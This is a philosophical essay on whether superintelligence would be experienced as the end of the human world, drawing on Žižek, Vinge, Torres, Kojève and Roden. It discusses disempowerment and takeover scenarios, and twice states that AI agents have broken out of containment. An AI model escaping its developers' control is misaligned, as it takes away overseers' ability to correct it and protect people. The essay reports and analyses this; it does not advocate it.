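# Would the arrival of superintelligence be experienced as the end of the human world?

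## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Superintelligence means a mind, usually imagined as a machine, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Writers have speculated since the 1960s about how it would affect humanity, and most have asked whether people would survive its arrival or keep control of it. Slavoj Žižek, a Slovenian philosopher who draws on Hegel and the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, asked instead what it would be like to go through a closely related event, and whether anybody would still be there to experience it.

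Žižek (2020), in *The Apocalypse of a Wired Brain*, starts from the prospect of a "wired brain", one linked directly to a digital machine and, through the machine, to other brains. Its owner could make things happen just by thinking about them, and could share another person's experience directly. If everyone were connected this way, the result would be what Žižek, taking the word from the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, calls the Singularity, a "divine-like global space of shared awareness". People in it would enter a new posthuman dimension, and this "cannot but be experienced as catastrophic, as the end of our world". Žižek then asks whether we will still be here to experience it in any human sense. *The digital police state* (Žižek, 2019), an earlier and freely available text, uses almost the same wording in its abstract and sets out the argument at length.

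That is three claims in two sentences, and they are easy to run together:

1. A new, posthuman condition begins.
2. The people who enter it feel it as the end of their world.
3. Perhaps nobody is left, in any human sense, to feel it.

They call for different kinds of evidence. Whether a posthuman condition has begun depends on what sort of beings exist after superintelligence arrives, and Žižek leaves this open. In a companion essay for The Philosophical Salon, he asks whether the Singularity would be the start of a higher realm, just the disappearance of humanity as we know it, or somehow both.

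The claim about feeling is psychological, but Žižek states it as a necessity ("cannot but"), which is much stronger than saying that most people would hate the Singularity. One person who entered it and enjoyed it should count as a counterexample. But because it is unclear who would remain, Žižek could reply that anyone who enjoys the Singularity is no longer one of us. If he can always reply this way, no evidence could count against the claim. To be worth testing, it needs a definition of "we" that doesn't depend on whether people enjoy the Singularity.

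The feeling and the doubt are also in tension, because a catastrophe that nobody undergoes is not experienced at all. They are compatible if the horror comes before the person has dissolved, or if something less than a person survives and suffers. Žižek argues for the second option in the 2019 text. But he also raises the possibility there that someone plugged into such a system might keep a sense of individuality and never know that a machine was steering them. That is hard to reconcile with "cannot but", since such a person would not experience a catastrophe.

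All of this depends on the technology. Žižek calls the scientific status of the idea dubious for the time being, though in the body of the article he treats outright dismissal as a way to avoid the fact that something new is happening. He adds that even a modest form of shared experience would change everything. A critic on the blog New Savanna, in *Has Žižek lost his mind or is he just lost in space?* (2020), thought this conceded far too much. The critic argues that the brain has no input and output ports, and that a neuron cannot distinguish an electrical pulse from its own brain from one that came from a stranger's. A massive link between brains might therefore produce confusion instead of the shared thought Žižek expects. The objection seems strong against the idea of harmonious shared awareness but weaker against the idea of catastrophe, since two people confused by such a link could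 well feel that their world was ending.

### The intelligence explosion

The word "Singularity" predates Kurzweil, and its older use has little to do with shared awareness. The argument behind that use comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than humans can. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

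Good's definition is close to what people now mean by superintelligence. Brundage (2015), reviewing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes it as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. Good did not present it as an end, however. He opens his paper by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build it before 2000.

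The argument is weak at the step from "a better machine" to "an explosion", and researchers still disagree about that step. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, and the difficulty grows faster than the machines' ability, the improvements slow down and stop.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, drew the darker conclusion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) forecast that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly after, "the human era will be ended". He would be surprised, he wrote, if such an intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

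Vinge reasoned by analogy with evolution. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world, which takes generations. Humans can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would stand to us roughly as we stand to other animals. Vinge called the point where this happens the Singularity, because our old models of the world stop working there (whether that makes posthuman minds unknowable is a separate question). He insisted that greater-than-human intelligence was the essence of the Singularity, and that without it, he thought, we would merely have a glut of technical riches.

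Vinge also distinguished two grades of superhuman mind. The weaker is a human-equivalent mind running very fast. The stronger is a different kind of mind. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which probably wouldn't produce a single human insight even if it ran at high speed for a thousand years.

"The human era will be ended" could mean extinction, which Vinge listed as a possibility, but it could also mean that humans survive and something else takes over the direction of events. Vinge pointed out that Good's machine would be no more our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and rabbits have survived alongside humans.

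By late 2026, Vinge's closing date of 2030 no longer looked far-fetched. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, if nobody deliberately slows development. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), one of those forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave more than even odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that takes AI past any human expert. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about 20 percent, because he doubts that the gains from AI improving AI would compound for long. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that evidence of faster AI research is not evidence that the gains will carry over to everything else. Even so, a 20 percent chance within about two years is not remote. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*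 (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled that twenty years earlier, sceptics like him had named signs that would make them panic, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, both of which have now happened.

### Two events with one name

Vinge's Singularity and Žižek's are different events, and either could happen without the other. A company could bring about Vinge's, in its most familiar form, by building a machine that outthinks everyone, without anyone ever putting a wire in a brain. Žižek's would happen if a billion people linked their brains and shared their experiences, even if the network were no smarter than its members had been and no superintelligence existed.

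Following the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Žižek asks in the 2019 text whether what comes after us will be a global consciousness or a "blind intelligence without awareness". In the second case, humans lose their value because intelligence no longer needs consciousness. He calls a third outcome the most realistic, in which a small upgraded elite rules over everybody else. His sentence about the end of our world refers only to the global consciousness. In *From catastrophe to apocalypse… and back* (2022), he again named the direct brain-machine interface as today's main candidate for the end of history.

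Vinge's essay blurs this contrast. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He suspected that amplifying human minds would be much easier than building artificial ones from scratch. He also expected that minds after the Singularity would copy and merge pieces of themselves. In the magazine version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that the problem is not only that humankind passes from centre stage, but also that the Singularity contradicts our most deeply held notions of being. Something like Žižek's event is therefore one form that Vinge's could take.

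The first event may also cause the second. According to Žižek, the case for Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, rests on fear of the separate machine: a higher intelligence left to itself will reduce us to gorillas in a zoo, so we had better join it. Žižek finds this calculation cynical, but if it is right about people's motives, the first event could push them into the second.

The distinction affects how far Žižek's claim extends. He reasons from the loss of the limits that separate one mind from another, on which he thinks our highest achievements depend. A superintelligent machine in a data centre removes none of those limits. People would still have to find words for what they feel, and would still misunderstand each other and die. They might still experience the machine's arrival as the end of their world, but that needs a separate argument, which Žižek has not given.

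### Posthumans, subjects and worlds

A posthuman is a being that descends from humans or their technology but is no longer human. Vinge's example is a person made immortal, whose mind has to keep growing to avoid repeating itself, until it has little fellow-feeling for the soul it started as. A machine that humans built and that went on to design its own successors would also count.

Transhumanism is the view that it would be good to use technology to exceed present human limits. Someone who wants to abolish ageing because longer lives would be better is a transhumanist, whether or not any posthuman ever exists. People can also expect posthumans and dread them. Vinge, who called himself a technological optimist, admitted that he would be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away than from twenty.

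"Subject" is the most difficult term. Philosophers use it for the one who experiences, speaks and acts. In an ordinary human life the same person does all three, but the arrival of superintelligence might separate them, so it helps to distinguish three senses of the word.

- The experiencer is the one who feels what happens. A patient with toothache is a subject in this sense even if she can do nothing about the tooth.
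- The author of a life makes the choices that shape it. A man who lets a program choose his wife and cast his vote (Žižek discusses both cases) still feels everything that follows, but he has given up authorship of a good part of it.
- The empty subject, which Lacan and Žižek write as $, is the bare gap left when a speaker fails to express himself fully. Žižek's example is Hugh Grant's character in *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, who stumbles so badly through a declaration of love that the stumbling itself shows he means it.

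Žižek holds that a speaker tries to represent himself and fails, and that the empty subject is the result of this failure. He denies that the speaker has a rich inner self that the right words would have expressed. The subject is also distinct from the person, who has feelings and memories, which is why Žižek can say that the person might drown in the Singularity while the subject survives.

The merger of minds threatens the experiencer most directly. If my thoughts and yours run together, it is no longer obvious how many experiencers there are, or whether I am one of them. This makes Žižek's question of whether we will still be here hard to answer for the merger. For separate machines, the answer may simply be yes, as long as they leave us alive, because each person would still have private experiences. But people could lose control over their own lives and over history. Disempowerment means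 that humans lose their influence over events and go on living. Succession means that artificial or posthuman minds replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, with or without human survivors.

The "world" in "the end of our world" means the shared practices, purposes and meanings within which a life makes sense. A world in this sense could end even though the planet would presumably still be there and the species might be too. When a town no longer keeps horses, its blacksmith may still have his forge, tools and skill, but the world in which being a good smith was a way to live is gone.

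## What would have to end for the human world to have ended?

A blacksmith can lose his world and stay in good health, so the end of a world and the end of a life are separate events. They are separate for humanity as a whole too, and people who call superintelligence the end of the human world could have at least five things in mind:

- Every human being dies.
- Humans turn into something else, by evolution or by technology, until nobody of the old kind remains.
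- Humans lose their dominance. They survive, but something else decides what happens on Earth.
- Humans, or whatever comes after them, lose a trait that made them human in the first place.
- The meanings people live by collapse, although the people are still there and have changed in no other way.

In the strict sense, a world is a set of shared practices and purposes, and only the collapse of meaning would end it. People also call the other four the end of the world, presumably because they expect each one to cause that collapse, though sometimes it wouldn't.

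### Six types of extinction

Even the death of all humans is harder to define than it looks, because philosophers do not agree on what "humanity" refers to, as *‘Humanity’*, a paper on the value of the species, points out. The philosopher Émile Torres has done the most to sort out the possibilities. Torres (2024), in *Human Extinction*, a history of the idea, distinguishes six types:

- In demographic extinction, the human population falls to zero.
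- In phyletic extinction, *Homo sapiens* evolves into a different species. Nobody has to die early for this to happen.
- In terminal extinction, our species dies out and stays gone, like the dodo.
- In final extinction, our species dies out for good and leaves no successors.
- In normative extinction, we do have successors, but they lack something that successors ought to have, such as consciousness.
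- In premature extinction, the end comes too early, before humanity has done something it ought to have done.

These differences matter in practice. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, calls the statement "I oppose human extinction" meaningless until the speaker explains what she means. When the heads of several AI companies signed a statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI, Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, argued that some of the signatories feared final or normative extinction but did not much mind terminal extinction.

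Torres considers the stock example of a machine that kills everyone to make paperclips. This is terminal extinction, because our species is gone. It isn't final extinction, because the machine is still there, and Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor. But it is normative extinction, because a successor that only makes paperclips lacks nearly everything we would want in one.

Broader definitions of "human" lead to stranger results. Nick Bostrom once defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, combines this with a minimal definition of extinction, on which humanity is extinct if there were instances of it at one time and none later. Under these definitions, humanity would survive even if a superintelligence killed all eight billion of us, because the superintelligence would itself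 be intelligent and come from Earth. That is a good reason not to use Bostrom's definition here, since somebody who asks whether the human world would end is asking about people. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use a stricter definition, which counts our descendants as human only if their moral status is at least comparable to ours.

Some cases in between are hard to judge. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the question of whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but digital emulations of human minds kept running. Suppose the emulations remembered our lives, told our jokes and carried on our feuds. Every biological human would be dead, but the human world, in the sense of practices and meanings, might have largely survived.

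None of the six types settles whether anyone would experience the end. Torres separates the process of Going Extinct from the resulting state of Being Extinct, which nobody can experience. Going Extinct could be worse to live through than other disasters of the same size, because people could no longer comfort each other, as they often do, by saying that it's not the end of the world. But Torres also imagines one machine that persuades people to stop having children, so that the species dies out over about 120 years, and another that kills everyone instantly and without warning. In the second case, nobody would experience the end. Humanity could therefore end in the most literal sense without anyone having the experience Žižek describes, though this doesn't refute his claim, which was about the merging of minds.

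The species and what people value about it can also be lost separately. Mantella (2026) gives an example of each case in *La dictadura del futuro*, a Spanish-language essay on Torres's book. If human minds ran as software on servers, the species could end while its valued traits continued. In the film *Planet of the Apes* (1968), *Homo sapiens* survives but has lost its humanity. Mantella suspects that people in the West would care very little about leaving the species if they could go on feeling, thinking, talking and judging.

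*Planet of the Apes* doesn't quite fit Torres's definition of normative extinction, which requires that successors replace us. The mute humans in the film are still our own species, but they have lost something essential. To cover them, the definition would have to include a species that loses its essential trait without dying out or being replaced. Alexandre Kojève was interested in this possibility.

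### How "man" can end while people live on

In a footnote to his published lectures on Hegel, *Introduction to the Reading of Hegel* (1947), the philosopher Kojève wrote that "Man properly so-called" disappears at the end of history. By this he meant action that negates what is given, along with error, and more generally the subject opposed to an object. He called this disappearance "not a cosmic catastrophe", since the natural world remains what it always was, and not a biological one either, since man stays alive as an animal in harmony with nature.

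The reasoning behind the note is roughly that an animal wants things like food, while a human being also wants other humans to recognise him and will risk his life for it. Fights over recognition produce masters and slaves, the slaves transform the world by their work, and the long struggle between the two is history. History ends when everyone recognises everyone else as free and equal. People then have nothing left to fight over, and the creature whose nature was to fight no longer exists, even though nobody has died. *Romantic bureaucracy* explains that, for Kojève, only a historical being, whose life the world has put in danger, is conscious of itself and therefore fully human. Kojève also held that there is time only where there is history, in a passage Boucher (1998) quoted in a seminar talk, so human time stops as well.

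Kojève wrote that, in practice, wars, bloody revolutions and philosophy would disappear, but art, love, play and whatever else makes people happy could go on indefinitely.

Kojève later decided that this was contradictory. In a long addition for the second edition, he argued that if man becomes an animal again, his art and his love must become animal too. People would build as birds build nests and give concerts like frogs and cicadas. They would be content, but one could no longer call them happy, and their speech would resemble the signals of bees. He believed he had found a way out on a trip to Japan, where nearly three centuries of peace had not turned people into animals. They had kept up the tea ceremony, Noh theatre and flower arranging as pure forms, with no political or practical purpose, which Kojève called "snobbery". *Back to the end of history* treats the snob as his alternative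 to a final return to animal life. Kojève discussed what it means for Man to die mostly in footnotes and asides, as *‘Round Dusk* observes, which may be why he left the matter so unsettled.

In both versions of Kojève's ending, "Man" disappears without anyone experiencing a catastrophe, because the people in the first are happy and those in the second are content. A superintelligent caretaker that kept everyone safe and well fed, and settled every dispute, would bring about something close to what he described. But it would be the end of Man only if Kojève is right that struggle makes us human, and there is little reason to think so. People in a village that has farmed in peace for six generations are still human. Kojève partly concedes this in his own addition, since the tea master he describes there isn't fighting anybody.

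Michel Foucault's "man" is even less tied to living bodies. In *The Order of Things* (1966), he used the word for a figure in European knowledge who is both the object that biology, economics and the study of language investigate and the subject whose limited mind makes the investigation possible. He argued that this figure did not exist before the end of the eighteenth century. Naturalists of the classical age sorted living things into tables without having to ask how they themselves could know anything. On the last page, Foucault called man a recent invention that may be nearing its end. He wrote that if the arrangements behind it crumbled, one could wager that man would vanish "like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea".

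Foucault's remark about the end of man is a conditional bet, though readers often take it as a prophecy. He said he could only sense the possibility of the event that would bring it about, without knowing what form it would take. Superintelligence is a plausible candidate, though Foucault was thinking about linguistics and psychoanalysis, not machines. If machines did all the biology and economics, those sciences would still be about humans, but humans would no longer be the ones who know. That might be humiliating, but it needn't be a catastrophe, because on Foucault's account the basis of European knowledge changed just as much around 1800, and he does not describe anyone who experienced that as the end of the world.

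### Five scenarios

A species can end without its world ending, and the end of "man" need not bother anyone. How often the five senses of "end" occur together depends on what superintelligence does. Five scenarios cover most of what people imagine.

In sudden extinction, a machine kills everyone within days. In slow displacement, machines take over one role after another, and the human population may dwindle afterwards. In a merger, people link their brains to machines and to each other, as in Žižek's Singularity. Under benevolent machine rule, a machine governs well and people live in comfort. In coexistence, superhuman systems remain tools, and people decide what to do with them.

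| Scenario | All humans die | Humans become something else | Humans lose dominance | An essential trait goes | Meanings collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, unless the machines have it | Yes, with nobody left to notice |
| Slow displacement | Possibly, at the end | No | Yes | Depends on the trait | Probably, for many people |
| Merger | No | Yes | Only those who stay out | Privacy goes, intelligence doesn't | Probably |
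| Benevolent machine rule | No | No | Yes | Only if struggle or self-rule is essential | Possibly |
| Coexistence with superhuman tools | No | No | No | Only if being the cleverest is essential | Possibly |

The line between coexistence and benevolent rule depends on what counts as losing dominance. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful human influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic way of regaining it. They note that this could happen while people survive and even prosper. Delegation alone doesn't meet this definition, so a country that lets a machine run its courts has not lost control if it could dismiss the machine and reopen the old courts. In practice, it may be hard to tell when people can no longer take back control, especially if they lose it gradually.

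Losing dominance doesn't by itself end a world. A peasant in medieval Burgundy had no influence over the long-term course of civilisation, but he had a parish, saints' days, neighbours to quarrel with and a field to pass on to his son. Under machine rule, every human would be in the peasant's position, including those who have influence now. His example doesn't show whether that would feel different if no human anywhere were in charge, because his lord was human.

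A merger with machines raises the question of what would happen to people who decline it. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, separates people who hope to become posthuman themselves from people who want separate machines to displace us, as an invasive species displaces the animals on an island. Torres expects both projects to end badly for ordinary humans, because posthumans who ran the world would have no use for us, would want the resources we consume, and so would have no reason to keep us. If that is right, a merger that began with no deaths would end in terminal extinction. But the argument needs a further premise about what posthumans would value. People spend a lot of money protecting pandas and ruined abbeys, which have little practical use and take up space, and posthumans might be more or less sentimental than we are.

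Under coexistence, nothing ends in most senses of the word, since everybody is alive and human, and humans are in charge. But the same was true of the blacksmith. Someone who built her life around proving theorems that nobody else could prove may likewise find that the activity has lost its point once a tool does it better.

The collapse of meaning is therefore possible in every scenario, but only sudden extinction makes it certain. Žižek's "end of our world" could happen without anyone dying or ceasing to be human, and it might not happen even if *Homo sapiens* disappeared, provided that emulations of people carried on their feuds.

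### Whose world would end?

Talk of "the human world" assumes that there is only one. Several writers deny that there ever was.

The philosopher Déborah Danowski and the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro argue in *The Ends of the World* (2017) that for the native peoples of the Americas, the world ended five centuries ago. Conquest and disease killed most of them, and the survivors and their descendants have lived since then in a world that other people took over. Kyle Whyte, a philosopher and member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation, writes in *Indigenous Science (Fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018) that many Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have regarded as a dystopia, and that stories about climate change leave this out when they put the catastrophe in the future.

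In *Who Would You Kill to Save the World?* (2023), the cultural theorist Claire Colebrook argues that "the world" to be saved in films about the end of the world is usually affluent Western society. The hunger and insecurity that represent the apocalypse in these films are conditions in which much of humanity has always lived.

Philosophers who write about worlds of meaning are open to the same complaint. The idea owes much to Martin Heidegger, who thought that a person always finds herself within a horizon of concerns that lets things make sense to her. *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, stresses that this horizon is precarious and needs constant upkeep. But the chapter also objects that Dasein, Heidegger's name for the human way of being, "has no race, no sex, no gender, no parents, doesn't eat". Actual people have all of these, and some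 have had to keep up their world while others tried to destroy it. The complaint applies more strongly to Kojève, whose premise denies full humanity to anyone without the right kind of history. It applies less to Foucault, who stated that his evidence came from European culture since the sixteenth century, so his face in the sand was never meant to represent everyone.

The historical point is right, but it weakens some senses of "end" more than others. It doesn't affect the death of all humans, because a machine that kills everyone kills people in every world. It doesn't affect transformation either, if the transformation reaches everyone. It does weaken the loss of human dominance, because humanity as a whole has never steered events. Some humans have, and others have lived with the results. To a people who lost their land to settlers, machine rule might look like a change of rulers. It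 could still be a change for the worse, because people can occasionally shame, sue or outvote settlers and might not be able to do the same to machines.

The collapse of meaning splits into as many claims as there are worlds, and "cannot but be experienced as catastrophic" would have to hold in each of them. That seems unlikely for a superhuman tool. A surgeon in Boston whose standing rests on her skill probably has more to lose from it than a herder whose days revolve around kin, animals and ritual. On the other hand, many worlds can end in the same year. European colonisation took centuries and left gaps where people could carry on, and software spreads much faster than that. The objection also gives Žižek something he needs, because it supplies real cases in which a world ended and people were there to know it. (The philosopher Jonathan Lear's study of the Crow people describes one of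 them closely.)

This leaves a narrower claim, that superintelligence could end some human worlds, perhaps most of them. Killing everyone would end them all, and short of that, merger is the most likely to do so. Unlike a surgical career, the limits Žižek cares about aren't local. People in every society have to put their thoughts into words, and they misunderstand each other. But these limits may not mean the same thing everywhere. Viveiros de Castro describes Amazonian peoples who hold that jaguars see themselves as human, and that a trained shaman can take up the jaguar's point of view and come back. People who grew up with that idea might think a shared mind very dangerous, but they would already have a place for it in their world.

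## Would posthuman minds break continuity with human existence?

Many people who write about superintelligence expect posthuman minds to break so deeply with human existence that no human could follow what happened afterwards. They doubt that anyone could enter such a mind's point of view and return, as a shaman does who takes up the jaguar's point of view and can still talk to his neighbours afterwards. Others expect no real break, because they regard intelligent machines as our children or as a later version of ourselves.

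Posthuman minds could break continuity with human existence in at least two ways, by no longer needing people or by becoming impossible for people to understand. Either could happen without the other. For example, a machine that baffled everyone alive could still need a technician to maintain it. David Roden, a philosopher at the Open University in Britain, has given an unusually exact account of what it would take for something we made to stop needing us.

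### The disconnection thesis

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) defends speculative posthumanism, the claim that descendants of present humans could cease to be human through technical change. The claim is neutral about whether this would be good or bad. Roden avoids the word "enhancement" because posthumans might lack some of our abilities and have others for which we have no concepts. He mentions the Borg in *Star Trek*, a collective with formidable technology whose members have lost most of their power to reflect or act for themselves. Speculative posthumanism also does not depend on Vinge's intelligence explosion, so it could be true even if superintelligence were impossible.

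Roden uses "human" in a narrow sense for the species *Homo sapiens* and in a wide sense (the "Wide Human") for the network that people form with their languages, legal codes, cities, tools and machines.

He puts the network first because people have never managed much without it. We divide 7,412 by 17 using numerals and a routine that other people worked out, not an inborn ability. The network may even have changed our bodies, since dairy farming favoured adults who could digest milk. The network also depends on people, because a city or a financial market would stop working without them. The Wide Human includes anything that depends on the network to keep functioning and contributes something to it, such as people, farm animals, phones and toothbrushes.

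Next, Roden defines descent broadly enough to cover machines. Something is a wide human descendant if it results from a technically mediated process that has one of two causes:

- a part of the Wide Human, whether biological, technological or both
- something that is already a wide human descendant.

The definition is recursive, so it can be applied to its own results. Suppose engineers build a machine, the machine designs a better one, and that one designs a third after the engineers have died. All three machines descend from us under this definition, because the engineers caused the first and each machine caused the next, even though the third might share no gene, material or habit with any human being.

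A wide human descendant is posthuman, according to Roden, if and only if it meets one of two conditions:

- it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration
- it is a wide descendant of something that has.

The descendants need a separate clause because they never belonged to the Wide Human and so could not have left it. Roden calls leaving it a disconnection, in which part of the network goes "feral" and becomes able to function and reproduce outside it.

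Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, adds that only agents can disconnect. Otherwise, every discarded phone would become posthuman when it stopped being useful. He requires little of an agent, only that it maintain itself and be able to exploit its surroundings to do so. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that he should have said more about the difference between an agent and a moral agent. That difference matters to the people left behind, because a self-maintaining machine might be unable to make a promise or feel bound by one.

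None of this involves a human essence, meaning a property that nothing could lack and still be human. If rationality were essential, for example, we could identify the loss of rationality as one route to posthumanity and ask how bad that loss would be. But Roden thinks our best explanations of how living things and societies came about don't need essences. Biologists explain new species by differences among particular organisms, and some philosophers regard a species as one large scattered individual, with organisms as its parts. Roden treats the Wide Human the same way. On this view, something ceases to be human by separating from the Wide Human, as a province secedes from a country, rather than by losing an essential property.

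Roden also considers a simpler test from the philosopher Nicholas Agar, under which posthumans are those who can no longer breed with ordinary humans. Roden objects that people may one day routinely move genes around in laboratories, and that the test doesn't apply to beings that don't reproduce sexually.

The comparison with secession also exposes a weakness in Roden's definition, which gives no rule for when one network has become two. Gene-edited settlers on Mars might make everything they need and lose contact with Earth, but still speak Portuguese and argue about football. The definition doesn't determine whether they have left the Wide Human or taken a piece of it with them. If they count as posthuman, becoming posthuman can be a much smaller change than the word suggests.

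### An AI agent and a machine economy

In 2013, Roden thought it obvious that existing AI had not disconnected, since humans had to build and maintain it and human artefacts had to power it. AI agents can do far more now, but they still have not disconnected, for the same reason. A machine economy that ran its own mines, power stations and chip factories would not depend on humans in these ways.

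| What it needs | A current AI agent | A self-maintaining machine economy |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | People run the grid and the data centre | Runs its own power stations |
| Hardware | People run the mines, chip factories and ships | Makes its own, though people supplied the first machines |
| Repairs | Technicians replace failed parts | Robots repair each other |
| Successors | People provide the money and computers to train them | Designs and builds its own |
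| Purposes | Developers train them in, and users set tasks | Possibly still those that people gave it |
| Safety from attack | People can cut the power | Needs people's tolerance unless it can defend itself |

An agent that breaks out of containment, as some have, has left its developer's control, but that alone doesn't change its column, because it still runs on a computer that people built and pay to power.

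Such an agent exposes a gap in Roden's definition. Belonging to the Wide Human requires both dependence and contribution. A program that hid on other people's servers and did nothing useful for anyone would depend without contributing, so under a literal reading it would already have left. Roden can't have meant that. His other description of disconnection, as the ability to function and reproduce outside the network, sensibly classes the program as a parasite that has not disconnected.

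The machine economy raises the opposite difficulty. One of Roden's examples is Economics 2.0, from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade with each other too fast for any mind that has to keep track of its own life story. They grind up inhabited planets to put the material to more "productive" use. This economy has plainly disconnected. But suppose a machine economy could do without people and went on making shoes for them because its builders had asked for shoes. It would have the capacity for independence without having used it. In 2013 Roden treated that capacity as enough, whereas his 2018 wording requires that a posthuman "now acts outside" the Wide Human. On the later wording, the shoemaking economy still belongs to the Wide Human. That would be little reassurance to its customers, who would depend on an economy that could do without them.

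Disconnection is also a poor guide to whether anyone's world has ended. If self-maintaining machines left for the asteroid belt and never came back, they would be fully posthuman, but a fishing village in Portugal could go on as before. Žižek's Singularity, by contrast, might involve no disconnection at all. If everyone joined the shared awareness and people still maintained the cables, the Wide Human would have changed completely without any part of it leaving. Roden treats the shift from hunting and gathering to settled life as this sort of revolution within the network.

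Roden concedes that even a real disconnection could be partial, and slow compared with a human lifetime. He imagines descendants who share a rich way of thinking that doesn't use language. They would gradually stop having beliefs that anyone could put into a sentence, and they might drift out of human society much as a new species splits from an old one. Some might keep a vestigial ability to talk to us, and the technology that produced them might also produce intermediaries who could think in both ways and translate. If this took three hundred years, the break might be complete by the end without any one person having lived through all of it.

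### The posthuman impasse

Roden argues that the prospect of posthumans puts us in a double bind. Our technology might produce them, and the results could be wonderful or terrible, so we seem to have a duty to work out in advance what their existence would be like and whether it would be good. He calls this accounting. But their experience might be too different from ours for us to judge this. Posthumans might, for instance, have no sense of being a lasting self, and most human ethics is about how a life goes for the one who lives it. The alternative, discounting, is to consider only the effects on humans and their modestly enhanced relatives. Roden thinks this is irresponsible, because we would be ignoring what may be the largest consequence of our actions.

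Roden answers that we can judge posthumans, but only once they exist. He expects disconnection to be "diachronically emergent", meaning that we can't infer the outcome from the starting conditions and have to let the process run. After it has happened once, observers could recognise the same causes and predict the next case. Roden concludes that if we have an interest in evaluating posthumans, we also have an interest in making some or becoming posthuman ourselves.

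Roden considers the objection that the first case might kill us, which he discusses as the precautionary principle. He replies that the strictest version forbids any technology whose long-term effects are uncertain, which would rule out almost every decision, including giving up technology. Under a more reasonable version, we would stop only if there were some evidence of danger, but he thinks this evidence will appear only when the technology is nearly ready. Nobody who read the logic of George Boole or Gottlob Frege in the nineteenth century could have foreseen the effects of computer programming, which builds on their work.

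Roden concludes more than this reply supports. It gives us a reason to continue research until the danger becomes visible, but not after that. We can learn a good deal about the danger without creating posthumans, and we can avoid the duty to evaluate what we make by not making it. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews took a more worrying lesson from Roden's later book, *Posthuman Life*, which is that we might notice we had been crossing a bridge only when we looked back from the other side. If so, we should still stop in time, but nobody would know how.

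Roden's caution counts against any claim to know what entering a posthuman condition must be like. If nobody can describe posthuman experience before it exists, nobody can know whether it would be catastrophic or blissful. Žižek could answer that he only needs to know how humans feel as they enter it, but that more modest claim would leave open how they felt afterward.

### Would the future be unknowable?

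Vinge drew a stronger conclusion than Roden. He thought science fiction writers had been the first to feel the coming breakdown of our models, as "an opaque wall across the future". They used to set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to an unknowable future only decades away. He thought that even our ideas of good and evil would no longer apply, because they are based on isolated minds that communicate slowly.

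In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked other writers and researchers to respond to Vinge's concept of the singularity. The exchange, published as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, ended with two weeks of open debate on a mailing list. Several participants accepted that superhuman minds might arrive but thought we could know something about them.

Hanson himself rejected the idea that no creature can understand those smarter than itself. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand us because it can't think abstractly about anything, whereas humans can, and already have sciences of mind that cover many possible minds besides their own. Nick Bostrom argued that we could predict a good deal from what a superintelligence wanted, since it would arrange the world accordingly, and that its makers should be able to influence what it wanted, though he allowed that a serious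 mistake could give it other values. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that any mind has to obey the laws of physics, and that some problems are too hard for any computer to solve efficiently.

The programmer Hal Finney (1998) responded to the popular claim that we would understand posthumans no better than ants understand us. He replied that insects predict the parts of human behaviour that matter to them rather well. A butterfly treats a large moving animal as a threat, and it is often right, as when a child is chasing it with a net. Lice and cockroaches have thrived among humans without understanding anything about human society. We might likewise predict some of what posthumans do, though we would understand almost nothing of what they think.

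Finney's argument shows that prediction is possible without understanding, but the insects in his example had an advantage that we might lack. Evolution fitted their instincts to creatures like us over a very long time, and a great many insects died in the process. People facing a new kind of mind would have to get their predictions right much sooner.

In his replies, Vinge admitted he had no decisive argument against Hanson. He kept the strong claim as an intuition and defended a milder one, that superhuman intelligence would produce progress "qualitatively less understandable" than anything before it. He had also come to find it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, with vast unconscious machinery supplying it with ideas. Such a mind would resemble a human being with extraordinarily good intuition.

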